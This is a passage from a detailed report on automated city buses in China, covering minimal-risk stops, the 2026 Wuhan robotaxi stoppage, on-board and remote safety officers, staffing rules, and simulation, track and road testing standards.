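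Shanghai's 2023 requirements said that a vehicle about to leave its operating conditions had to stop before it did so, and that one already outside them had to begin the minimal-risk stop immediately. A later consultation draft of the city's new testing measures, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, required a minimal-risk strategy that could include changing lanes. Changing lanes can let the bus reach the kerb, but it needs more working sensors than a straight stop and exposes the bus to traffic from behind.

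Minimal-risk stops are easier to plan for buses because engineers can survey the whole route beforehand. They can mark tram crossings, junctions, tunnels and fire-station exits as places where the bus should not stop, and record the nearest safe stopping place beyond each one. After a fault, the bus's software must determine which of these safe places the bus can still reach with its working equipment. An operator should ask to see this map and a list of the faults that would make the bus stop where it is, regardless of the map.

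### Warning traffic, releasing passengers and restarting

Under the 2023 requirements, the vehicle had to switch on its hazard lights during a minimal-risk stop, suspend them only while changing lanes so that other drivers could see the indicator, and keep them on after the driving system shut down. The later draft adds a warning device for use after a fault or crash, and reflective equipment for use at night. A human driver can also walk back and put a warning triangle on the road, but if the driver's seat is empty, someone who arrives later has to do it.

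If the speed sensor or door computer fails, the software that keeps the doors closed while the bus is moving can lock passengers in, so the doors need a manual release that works without power. But getting out may be more dangerous than staying inside. Chinese buses have their doors on the right, so if a bus is stranded in a middle lane, they open onto moving traffic. Passengers should normally stay inside until someone has stopped the traffic, but they have to leave at once if there is smoke. Someone has to tell them whether to stay or leave, through an intercom with its own power supply if no employee is on board.

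Under the 2023 requirements, automated driving stayed off after the vehicle was restarted until a person activated it. It could be activated only if the self-check passed, the data recorder was working and no software update was interfering. After a crash, the vehicle normally had to remain stationary until it passed a safety check. Before a bus moves off again, staff should also confirm that nobody who got off is standing in a blind spot beside it.

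A successful restart doesn't prove that the fault has gone. A loose connector may work again until the bus hits another pothole, and a computer that froze because of a faulty map file will freeze again at the same place. The vehicle had to keep detailed data from 90 seconds before a minimal-risk stop to 30 seconds after it, which engineers can examine before the bus carries passengers again.

### More than 100 robotaxis stop in Wuhan

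On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's ride-hailing service, Apollo Go, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). In a video quoted by GDN Online, a traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, but the official statement gave no exact figure.

The Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan stopped at junctions, on elevated roads and in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) concluded that they had not activated an emergency protocol, but also described flashing hazard lights, so at least part of the stopping procedure may have worked. It is hard for an observer outside the car to tell a completed minimal-risk stop in a live lane from a car that has frozen.

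Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, the longest reported wait. Clearing all the roads may have taken longer. The police officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, which was partly luck, since Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

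Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. That could mean a failed server, a faulty update or a lost network connection. The cars must have shared something that failed, since 100 independent faults on one evening are not a credible explanation. Any redundancy inside each car did not protect against this shared failure.

Traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff. Some weeks later, the industry ministry and other agencies suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, told local governments to strengthen safety reviews, and stopped companies from expanding or starting new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Guangzhou still began trials with ten larger automated buses in late October, so the suspension had either ended by then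 or did not apply to them. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law published in August would let authorities suspend automated driving systems that pose a road safety risk.

### What carries over to buses

A bus fleet can fail in the same way, because its vehicles may share software, maps, servers and a mobile network. A failure would involve fewer vehicles, but each could hold many more people. Ten of Guangzhou's 8.5-metre buses have a total of 200 seats, plus standing room.

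At present, recovery after a stop depends mainly on whether a safety officer is aboard. The officer can calm passengers, put out a warning triangle and, if the bus has working manual controls, drive it out of the lane. The national safety standard that takes effect in July 2027 includes a mandatory override for deactivating the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An override does little to clear a lane if nobody is there to drive, or if the bus has no steering wheel, like the one in Xiong'an. An operator that removes its safety officers to save wages therefore also loses its fastest way to recover a stopped bus.

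City buses generally travel more slowly than cars on an elevated ring road, which makes rear-end collisions less severe. Operators that run automated and conventional buses on the same route, as in Guangzhou, can send the next conventional bus to pick up stranded passengers.

The best protection against a mass stoppage is to update buses in stages, so that a new fault doesn't reach all of them at once. An operator with 50 buses could install a software or map update on five, run them for a week and then update the rest. Staged updates don't help if a server or network fails, so each bus also needs to be able to reach a safe stopping place without outside help. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, already requires remotely supervised vehicles to have redundant systems that can bring them to a minimal-risk condition if communication fails.

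### Reaching a stranded vehicle

Shanghai's new measures for testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises Article 15 in English as requiring the operator to dispatch staff to the scene within 15 minutes of a failure if the vehicle cannot continue. The operator would still comply if staff arrived later, because the deadline applies to when they are dispatched.

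The rule covers Level 4 vehicles, which can include buses, only when they are undergoing road tests or demonstration without a safety officer on board. The final version allows 15 minutes for sending staff to the scene (派员赶赴现场), down from two hours in the consultation draft.

The 15 minutes start when the failure occurs, even if the control room notices it later. If a bus stops and loses its connection at the same time, staff may spend several of those minutes working out what has happened. The draft required a backup control link for vehicles without an officer on board, which would help unless both links relied on the network that failed.

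Fifteen minutes is a reasonable limit for one bus. In a stoppage like Wuhan's, how quickly passengers got help would depend on how many crews the operator has. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes per vehicle, including travel, they would take three hours and 20 minutes to deal with 100 vehicles, and passengers in the last ten would wait about three hours for a crew. A city that wants to prevent this also needs to set a limit on arrival times and require operators to show that they can meet it when a large part of the fleet stops at once.

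## Human oversight on board and from a control room

On nearly all automated bus routes in China, a safety officer rides on board and spends most of the day watching the system drive. Having someone already on the bus is much better than relying on a crew that sets out 15 minutes after a breakdown.

### From bus driver to safety officer

China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles charting new path* (2025) describes Ding Pingshun, who drove buses for 22 years in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, and now sits in the back corner of a nine-seat automated bus, holding a tablet. Jinan's public transport group began testing the bus in June 2025 on a 6.4-kilometre route with traffic lights, pedestrian crossings, lane changes and U-turns. An onboard display colours nearby objects by distance. Ding said the bus had performed well and decided for itself when to stop or go round an obstacle.

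From the back of the bus, the officer can see the passengers well, but he has a worse view of the road than he had as a driver. Officers on Tongxiang's buses sit in the driver's seat, where they can see the road well but have a worse view of the passengers.

The hardest part of an officer's job, on board or in a control room, is judging when to intervene. Suppose a bus is travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², it needs 17 metres to stop. If the officer waits until the bus is that close, then takes one second to notice that it is not slowing and to hit the brake, nine metres remain and the bus has to brake at 3.8 m/s². If he takes 1.5 seconds, it has to brake at 7.1 m/s², and after two seconds less than a metre is left. An officer therefore has to act before he can be sure that the bus has made a mistake, and some takeovers will turn out to be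 unnecessary. A display of where the bus is set to start braking would help him more than one showing only what it has detected.

Officers also do a bus driver's non-driving work, such as helping frail passengers to a seat, dealing with quarrels and explaining why the bus has stopped. Martelaro and colleagues point out that American operators must also assist people with disabilities, and that in 2022 there was no industry standard for wheelchair ramps and restraints that work without a driver. An officer who is securing a wheelchair can't watch the road, so the bus should stay at the stop until the officer is back in position.

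### How long a takeover takes

At 40 km/h, a bus covers 22 metres during a two-second takeover. Braking at 5 m/s² adds 12 metres, so the bus stops about 35 metres from where the officer began to react. Software with a half-second delay would stop it in 18 metres. At 20 km/h, the officer would stop the bus in 14 metres with the same takeover time and braking, which is one more reason to run supervised buses slowly.

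Two seconds is also quick. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no danger. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, so these figures overestimate the time needed to respond to a child running into the road. But they also leave out the time needed to notice a problem, because the simulator prompted the drivers to take over. Software that has missed a cyclist won't prompt the officer, so he has to spot the problem himself.

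Many small shuttles have a joystick instead of a steering wheel, and Martelaro and colleagues found it unclear how well people could use one in an emergency. An emergency-stop button is faster to use, but it can't move the bus out of danger, as an attendant found in Las Vegas in 2017 when a lorry reversed into a stationary shuttle.

Giving the operator the final say does not make every human decision safer than the software's. During the Tokyo Games, a shuttle operator overrode the automated system, wrongly assuming that a blind athlete could see the shuttle and would not cross, and the shuttle struck the athlete. Martelaro and colleagues attribute the collision to poor teamwork between person and machine rather than to human error alone.

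### Staying alert when almost nothing happens

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report every double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four over the next hour and a half. A city street is more interesting than a clock face, which should help a safety officer stay attentive. However, the officer may wait weeks for an event that matters, whereas the double jumps came every two or three minutes on average.

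Shenzhen's B888 averages about 10 km/h, so one bus covers about 80 kilometres in an eight-hour shift. If its software made a dangerous error every 2,000 kilometres, the officer would have to intervene about once in 25 shifts. At one error every 20,000 kilometres, he would intervene about once in 250 shifts, or roughly once a year. He would probably be worse at intervening, but passengers could still be safer overall. For example, if he caught 80 per cent of errors at the higher error rate and only 50 per cent at the lower one, the average number he missed over 20,000 kilometres would still fall from two to 0.5.

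A 2016 study by Funkhouser and Drews, cited by Martelaro and colleagues, found that people reacted more slowly the longer they had been disengaged from driving, even if another task had kept their minds busy. Giving officers puzzles or paperwork to keep them awake is therefore unlikely to help. Aviation research also suggests that pilots' manual skills can decline as they rely more on automation, while the situations that still need a pilot become harder.

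In the best-known failure of this kind of supervision, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The person behind the wheel did not take control until a second before the collision. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while the automated system was driving, which left an inattentive human as the main safeguard.

Cameras can detect closed eyes or a phone in the hand, but not whether a person's mind is wandering. China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the user is able to take over. Shanghai's consultation draft called for such monitoring on Level 3 test vehicles but did not list it for Level 4 vehicles. The omission fits the definition of Level 4, in which the system does not depend on a person to take over, but it leaves a gap in oversight while operators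 still rely on the safety officer to catch errors.

Rotating officers between supervising and driving is probably a better remedy than cameras. An officer could supervise for an hour and then drive a conventional bus, which would break up the monitoring and maintain their driving skills. Guangzhou could arrange this fairly easily on its mixed routes.

### The national staffing rule

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for one driver or safety officer on board every automated bus, whatever its level of automation. They also limit automated buses to fixed routes on roads that are enclosed, relatively enclosed or simple, and where traffic risks are under control.

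Officers need training in the technology and the transport service, and must know traffic law, the route and how to operate the system. They must also be able to take control and handle emergencies, and hold the professional qualifications for their type of transport. When the driving functions change, the operator has to retrain them promptly. Officers learn where a bus tends to go wrong, so after an update they may watch for a weakness that engineers have fixed and miss a new one.

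The guidelines set no minimum number of training hours. An industry standard from the China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025), *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范*, covers the competence, training and assessment of safety staff, but it is voluntary unless a permit or contract requires it. Shanghai's draft concentrated on officers' records, requiring a licence for the type of vehicle, at least three years' driving experience and no history of drink-driving or of responsibility for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone.

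The ministry allows remote supervision of "fully autonomous" taxis in designated areas if the city government approves and there is at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. "Fully autonomous" means Level 5, the grade with no limits on operating conditions. Level 3 and Level 4 taxis need an officer on board, which on a strict reading includes Baidu's Level 4 robotaxis.

In practice, local rules for tests, demonstrations and pilots matter more than the ministry's guidelines. These apply only to vehicles with national product approval, so cities can try out vehicles without it. The guidelines also let local authorities set stricter requirements but don't mention looser ones.

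### Can a Chinese bus run with nobody on board?

Several places now allow remote officers. The table draws on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an unofficial catalogue. A dash means the catalogue's summary gives no ratio.

| Place and start date | Remote officers per vehicle | Activities and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Yantai, 1 May 2026 | — | Tests and commercial demonstrations of low-speed Level 4 vehicles, including shuttles |
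| Pingshan district, Shenzhen, 11 May 2026 | — | Tests, demonstrations and paid pilots with an empty driver's seat, including passenger transport |
| Huzhou, 1 July 2026 | — | Tests through to commercial operation; officer on board or remote |
| Jiangmen, 25 September 2026 | At least 1:3 | Tests, demonstrations and paid pilots with an empty driver's seat |
| Xinjiang, 30 September 2026 | — | Tests and demonstrations; officer on board or remote |
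| Shanghai, 30 October 2026 | 1:1, or as low as 1:3 with approval | Tests and demonstrations of Level 4 vehicles |

A safety officer may still be on board when the driver's seat is empty, sitting elsewhere as Ding does. Shanghai's rules are clearer because they refer to vehicles with no safety officer inside. The consultation draft expressly included buses (客车) among the vehicles eligible for tests and demonstrations, so Shanghai appears to allow a bus to run with no staff on board in a trial. Under the draft, a developer first had to pass track tests with no officer inside and road tests with one in the driver's seat. Test vehicles could not carry passengers, and demonstration vehicles could carry only volunteers who had signed an agreement.

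Yantai's rules are the most direct route for a small shuttle. They cover vehicles with a top design speed of 40 km/h and require a mode in which a person assists the vehicle remotely. The city's culture and tourism bureau helped issue them, so the shuttles may be mainly for sightseeing.

Under Beijing's October 2025 measures, trials with a safety officer come before trials without one. In Xinjiang, a vehicle with an officer on board generally needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing before a demonstration, while one with a remote officer needs 5,000 kilometres. Jiangmen requires remote officers to complete 40 hours of training and 50 hours of remote operation, which is more specific than anything in the ministry's guidelines.

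These permissions have not yet changed everyday service, and the ministry's guidelines still call for an officer on board regular buses.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

One way a remote officer can help a bus is remote assistance, in which the officer gives advice or permission and the bus continues to drive itself. For example, if a parked van blocks the lane, the bus stops behind it and sends a request to cross the centre line. The officer checks the camera images and approves a path, which the bus follows once there is a gap in the oncoming traffic. Because the bus is stationary while it waits for approval, a one-second network delay delays the passengers by about a second.

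In remote driving, the officer steers and brakes through the network, so network delay is dangerous. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the officer's screen and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a bus travelling at 40 km/h moves 3.3 metres in that time. If the officer also needs a second to react, the bus moves 14 metres before it responds, compared with less than four metres at 10 km/h.

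Delay also makes steering unstable, as it does when the software is in control. By the time the remote driver corrects a drift seen on the screen, the bus may already be straightening up. Drivers can learn to handle a steady delay more easily than one that varies.

The worst case in remote driving is a frozen picture, because the last image may show a clear road. The bus therefore has to stop by itself when valid commands no longer arrive. If it waits half a second at 15 km/h, it travels two metres before it begins to brake. Remote driving is suitable for moving a stranded bus out of a junction at little more than walking pace, but it is a poor way to avoid a pedestrian.

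Chinese rules don't always separate remote monitoring from remote driving. Jiangmen uses the term "remote driving" for monitoring by an officer who can intervene, even if the vehicle normally drives itself. Shanghai's draft required Level 4 vehicles without an officer on board to support both functions and to accept emergency instructions from the police. A series of recommended communications standards covers remote driving over 5G, including emergency takeover of urban service vehicles and the transmission of sound and video.

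The transport ministry's research academy (2025) described a remote safety officer's shift in its drafting notes for a taxi standard, *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范*. The officer takes an alcohol test, then checks the console, the network and the vehicle. The officer reports any problem during the shift and, depending on its severity, takes control of the vehicle, pulls it over or works with ground staff. Customer-service staff calm the passengers. Before leaving, the officer repeats the equipment checks and waits for the operations platform to confirm.

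The academy consulted Baidu, Didi, Pony.ai and WeRide, and found that practices differed between companies. A version for buses would also need to include checking the interior cameras before the bus restarts, in case someone has stood up to see what is happening.

### One officer for three vehicles

Suppose each of three buses needs help 5 per cent of the time, and the buses' problems are independent. The chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

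3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

That is about three and a half minutes in an eight-hour shift, which seems tolerable, but the length of each request matters as well as the average. A bus that needs help for five per cent of a shift needs 24 minutes of it. If that help is spread over 30-second requests, a second bus rarely waits long, but if it is needed all at once, a second bus that stops in a live lane could wait for most of the 24 minutes.

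The officer is busy with at least one bus 14 per cent of the time and cannot properly watch the others during those periods. One officer can therefore oversee three vehicles if the buses signal for help and wait somewhere safe, but not if they depend on someone noticing an error within two seconds.

Sharing officers across the fleet reduces waiting. If 17 officers are each assigned three of 51 buses, at least one officer has two buses needing help at once about 12 per cent of the time. If any officer can answer any request, the 51 buses need only two or three officers on average and almost never more than 17. However, an officer may then have to help a bus on an unfamiliar route without having seen what happened in the minutes before it stopped.

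None of this holds if the buses fail together. Suppose a tenth of each bus's need for help comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a network failure. All three then need help at once about 0.5 per cent of the time, roughly 40 times as often as if their problems were independent. A larger pool does not solve this, because in a stoppage like Wuhan's every officer would have several vehicles needing help at once. A network failure could also cut the officers off from all the vehicles.

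### Whether to keep somebody on board

The main argument for removing the officer from the bus is that it would save money. Wages make up as much as 60 per cent of conventional bus costs in Guangzhou. If all of that went to drivers, replacing them with one remote officer for every three buses would cut total costs by up to 40 per cent, before the operator paid for ground crews, a control room and somebody to answer passengers. Shanghai's default of one remote officer per vehicle would save nothing on officers.

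People are bad at staying alert for rare emergencies, so a bus that is safe only with an alert officer is not safe enough. A supplier may also leave faults unfixed because it expects the officer to catch them. These are good reasons to give last-second takeovers little credit in a safety case, but weak reasons to remove the officer. Even an officer who catches only half of the software's errors makes the bus safer, as long as mistaken interventions cause fewer crashes than the officer prevents.

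The best case for keeping staff on board rests mainly on tasks other than taking over the driving, such as recovering a stranded bus, helping a passenger who has fallen or getting people out in a fire. Martelaro and colleagues cite a survey in which people thought that automated buses could make the roads safer but felt less safe inside them. They also describe a US government analysis of bus automation up to Level 2, which found that a skilled operator offset many of the hazards. Nobody had done the same analysis for Levels 3 to 5, so the finding doesn't establish whether a Level 4 bus needs a skilled operator.

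Europe has begun to test scheduled buses without a safety driver. Stavanger in Norway received permission for one, according to IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026). In Finland, the City of Tampere announced in *Driverless robot bus* (2026) that line 301, which feeds a tram line, would run without a safety driver under remote supervision from 24 June 2026. Tampere's service shows that a regular line can run this way, but a few months on one feeder route provide little evidence of how such a bus would handle rare emergencies or crowding in Guangzhou.

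For now, it is sensible to keep an employee on board larger Chinese buses but change the job. The employee would look after passengers, stop the bus if something seemed wrong and move it after a breakdown, while the software and its independent safety check handled anything that needed a response within two seconds. Before removing the employee, an operator could run the route for several months with the employee told to leave routine problems to the control room. The operator could log every time the employee still had to step in, including to help a passenger, to learn what work the control room could not do.

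## Simulation, track and road tests

An automated bus could run for months without anyone stepping out in front of it from behind a stopped bus, and testers can't ask a real person to do it. So they reproduce the situation thousands of times in a simulator and a few times on a closed track with a dummy, then use road tests to check how the bus behaves in real traffic.

### From a description to a single run

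*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary words. For example, an automated bus passes another bus at a stop, and a pedestrian hidden behind the stopped bus walks into the lane. A logical scenario lists the parameters of this situation and gives a range for each. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so that testers can repeat it. It becomes a test case when they add a condition for passing, such as that the bus must not touch the pedestrian.

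The ranges below are illustrative. For a real route, testers would take them from its speed limits, stops and passengers.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated bus | 15–40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 3–8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Gap between the sides of the two buses | 0.5–2 m | 1 m |
| Distance ahead when the pedestrian comes into view | 5–40 m | 15 m |
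| Pedestrian | Adult or child | Child |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry |
| Load | Empty or full | Full |

In every run, the pedestrian stops in the middle of the lane. If the pedestrian kept walking, a bus that had detected nothing might pass the test because the lane happened to be clear when it arrived.

Time to collision is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For a bus travelling at speed v towards a point d metres ahead,

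time to collision = d/v

A bus travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds with a child 15 metres ahead. If the bus has slowed to 15 km/h by the time the child is 10 metres ahead, it rises to 2.4 seconds. Testers often record the lowest value in a run as a measure of how close the bus came to a crash. This works poorly for near misses to the side, because a bus that passes 20 centimetres from someone standing at the kerb is not on a collision course and so has no time to collision.

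### The same scenario in three settings

If testers try speeds and distances in steps of 5, walking speeds in steps of 1 km/h and gaps in steps of half a metre, the table produces 9,216 concrete scenarios. One computer simulating each scenario for 20 seconds in real time would finish in just over two days. A track crew that needed ten minutes per run would take 192 eight-hour days.

The main advantage of simulation is that it can show the conditions under which a bus starts to fail. Testers can move a simulated child a metre closer on each run until the bus hits her, then see how that limit changes on a wet road. But a simulation can't reveal behaviour that its developers didn't model. If the simulated brakes always respond after 0.2 seconds, more runs won't reveal that the real brakes sometimes take 0.4 seconds.

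A track test uses the real sensors, computers, brakes and tyres. The crew can park a real bus at a mock stop, pull a child-sized dummy out from behind it, and concentrate on cases that were close to the limit of what the system could handle in simulation. But the dummy does not hesitate or glance over its shoulder as a child might, and a track has few of the reflections, signs and parked bicycles that can confuse perception on a street.

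Testers cannot stage the dangerous part of the scenario on a public road, but they can measure how fast the automated bus passes each stopped bus, how much room it leaves, and how soon it detects people who emerge safely farther ahead. These measurements show whether the simulation and track tests started from realistic conditions. For example, good test results at 20 km/h are of little use if the bus passes stops at 35 km/h on the road.

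The national standard GB/T 44850-2024 divides testing in a similar way. It explicitly covers buses, according to *Driving safety test items and methods for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2024). It assigns basic driving skills to the track and recommends public roads for testing lawful and considerate driving, and either a track or simulation for emergencies.

### Collecting scenarios and choosing runs

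Experts derive some scenarios from traffic law, the system's specifications and known hazards. Others come from crash records and recordings of everyday driving. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts cannot think of every combination, while recordings contain only what happened at the places and times recorded. Motorway recordings, for example, will include few people hurrying for a bus. An operator can add scenarios from its own route, for instance by installing cameras on its conventional buses before the automated ones arrive.

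One company's recordings are unlikely to cover every scenario. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe a European project that lets testers search several scenario databases through one access point. A second project is developing ways to measure how complete and representative the results are.

Testers then choose concrete values from the ranges. An even grid is easy to explain but leaves gaps. If the software fails only when the child appears between 11 and 14 metres ahead, a grid with points at 10 and 15 metres misses the failure. A finer grid narrows the gaps, but halving the step for four parameters multiplies the number of runs by about 16.

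Random sampling can draw values as often as they occur in traffic, which gives realistic runs but few dangerous ones. If a person emerges within 15 metres on one pass in 10,000, a random sample of 9,216 passes would include about one such case. Testers can instead make half their runs dangerous, then give each dangerous run a weight of 1/5,000 when they estimate how often the bus would crash in service.

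A third method uses an algorithm to search for failures. It repeatedly varies the scenario and keeps the changes that reduce the time to collision. This finds failures quickly, but it may keep finding one kind, such as those involving a fast pedestrian on a wet road, and miss others. It also works best when a small change in the scenario causes a small change in the result. Neurohr and colleagues warn that learned perception can break this assumption, because a slight change in an image may make the software misclassify an object. For a bus route, a coarse grid followed by a search around every failure seems a sensible compromise, with some random runs to catch what both missed.

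Simulated results become an estimate of risk when testers combine them with the frequency of each scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply three quantities and add up the results for all scenarios:

risk = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Suppose people emerge close to the bus twice every 10,000 kilometres, and the simulated bus hits one in 500 of them. The estimated rate is then one collision per 2.5 million kilometres, which is slightly farther than Guangzhou's whole automated bus fleet had travelled by October 2025. If people actually emerge ten times as often, the risk is ten times higher, even though every simulated run was correct.

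### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that have been tested, so it depends on which situations are listed. A route with ten stops, three kinds of light, two kinds of weather and two levels of crowding has 120 combinations. A supplier that has tested 108 of them can report 90 per cent coverage. The missing 12 might be spread across the route, or they might include every stop on crowded, rainy nights, which would be much worse. An operator should ask for the list of gaps along with the percentage.

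High test coverage means little if the list of scenarios is incomplete. If the list has no entry for a child chasing a ball, nobody will notice that the test is missing. Comparing the list with new recordings from the route can reveal such gaps. If 20 of the latest 1,000 encounters match nothing on the list, it lacks about 2 per cent of what the bus meets, plus anything too rare to have appeared in the recordings. Neurohr and colleagues argue that the list needs continual updating in any case, because new kinds of vehicle appear and people change how they behave around automated ones.

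### Checking a simulator against a real vehicle

To check a simulator, testers run the same concrete scenario in it and on a track, then compare the results. *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at the Chinese carmaker Changan. The team ran the driving software in a simulated vehicle, using four types of scenario with six trials of each. The timing of the vehicle's actions differed by less than 5 per cent between simulator and track, and the curves showing how its control values changed over time had a correlation above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

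A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure is

r = covariance(x, y) / (σₓ × σᵧ)

where x and y are the real and simulated values and σ is the spread of each. Dividing by the spread removes any difference in scale. If a real bus brakes at up to 4 m/s² and the simulated one follows the same curve at half the strength, r is exactly 1, yet the simulated bus needs twice the distance to brake. Testers should therefore also compare stopping distances in metres, peak braking and, for a bus, jerk.

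Comparing a simulation with a real bus checks the simulation only under the conditions tested. Agreement for an empty bus on a dry road is little evidence of agreement for a full bus in the rain. To test whether the software would have detected a child, the simulator must also produce camera images and lidar points, which have to be compared separately with real recordings.

ISO, the international standards body, has guidelines for judging a virtual test environment as a whole. They apply to closed-loop tests and tests on recorded data, but do not cover how to validate individual sensor or vehicle models. A simulator can therefore meet the guidelines and still model a bus's air brakes poorly. Op den Camp and de Gelder call for validation of track equipment too, including the dummies and the objects that hide them. A dummy that reflects radar more strongly than a child does would make the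 test too easy.

### Which crashes a careful driver could avoid

No vehicle can stop for somebody who steps out one metre ahead, so testers must separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, requires a system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If a modelled competent and careful driver would have avoided a crash, it counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. In one version of the model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

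The regulation applies the model to cars that cut in, move out of the lane to reveal another vehicle, or brake ahead. To extend it to the hidden pedestrian, suppose the clock starts when the pedestrian comes into view. The gradual build-up costs about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds at full speed, so the driver stops in roughly

d = 1.45v + v²/(2 × 7.6)

The table compares this with automated braking that starts after half a second.

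| Speed | Driver model at 7.6 m/s² | Same driver limited to 5 m/s² | Software at 5 m/s² | Braking the software needs to match the driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 10 m | 11 m | 6 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 19 m | 11 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 40 km/h | 24 m | 28 m | 18 m | 3.3 m/s² |

A bus with standing passengers should brake at 7.6 m/s² only as a last resort. If its software does react in half a second, it can stop in the same distance as the driver with less than half the braking force.

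This quick reaction also makes the driver model too lenient as the only standard. In the concrete scenario, with the child 15 metres ahead, the model driver would still hit her at about 17 km/h, so the crash counts as unavoidable, even though the software could stop in time by braking at 3.2 m/s².

The starting speed matters even more. The model begins when a risk appears and uses the vehicle's speed at that moment, but a careful bus driver slows down before passing a stopped bus. If a pedestrian emerges 12 metres ahead, the model driver can stop in time from 20 km/h but not from 30 km/h. Testers should therefore base the starting speed on how fast careful bus drivers pass that stop. Otherwise a supplier could make avoidable crashes unavoidable by running the bus faster.

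China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 will also require automated systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. This requirement is hard to quantify. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride with drivers and rate their driving. Researchers then derive acceptable limits from the ratings. So far its developers have demonstrated the method only for following distances on highways. For buses, experienced driving instructors could rate both how a driver passes a stop and how the ride feels to a standing passenger.

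### The three Chinese test methods

GB 44721 relies on three recommended standards for its confirmation tests, one each for simulation, track and road. The simulation standard, GB/T 47025-2026, took effect on 28 January 2026, according to MPR's *China Releases GB/T 47025-2026 for Automated Driving Simulation Testing* (2026). The summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* says it covers test procedures, technical requirements and the credibility of the simulation tools, but gives no number of runs or pass mark. China's road traffic safety association (中国道路交通安全协会) has a separate, voluntary standard, *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025), for testing in simulation whether vehicles obey traffic rules.

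The standard for track tests is GB/T 41798, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2022). Testers select the test items that match the roads in the vehicle's operating conditions. *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the items in the table, plus tests of manual takeover and the minimal-risk stop.

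| Group | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and signals | 6 | Speed limits, bends, traffic lights |
| Road layout and obstacles | 9 | Tunnels, roundabouts, roadworks |
| Pedestrians and bicycles | 3 | A pedestrian on a crossing, a cyclist in the lane |
| Surrounding vehicles | 5 | A car cutting in, an oncoming car over the centre line |
| Emergency avoidance | 4 | A pedestrian crossing the road, a car ahead braking hard |
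| Stopping | 3 | A set stopping point, two kinds of bus platform |

The vehicle must pass each selected item in all three attempts. Crossing a solid line, ignoring the speed limit, using the wrong lights or hitting roadside equipment counts as a failure. Testers must not change the software or hardware during the tests, so the results apply to one version of the system.

Several requirements are specific to buses or to commercial vehicles in general:

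- Testers run the vehicle nearly empty and again at its maximum permitted mass, whereas a car needs only one load.
- At a red light, a commercial vehicle must stop no more than four metres short of the line and start within five seconds of the light turning green. The limits for cars are two metres and three seconds.
- At an ordinary platform, a bus must pull in at the first attempt, without reversing, and line its doors up with the boarding area. The edge of the step must be within 0.3 metres of the inner side of the lane. The doors must start to open within three seconds of the bus stopping.

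The extra room at red lights makes gentle braking easier. The platform test checks whether the bus can dock, but its pass conditions do not include anyone caught in the doors or a cyclist squeezing past as the bus pulls in. An operator needs to add those cases.

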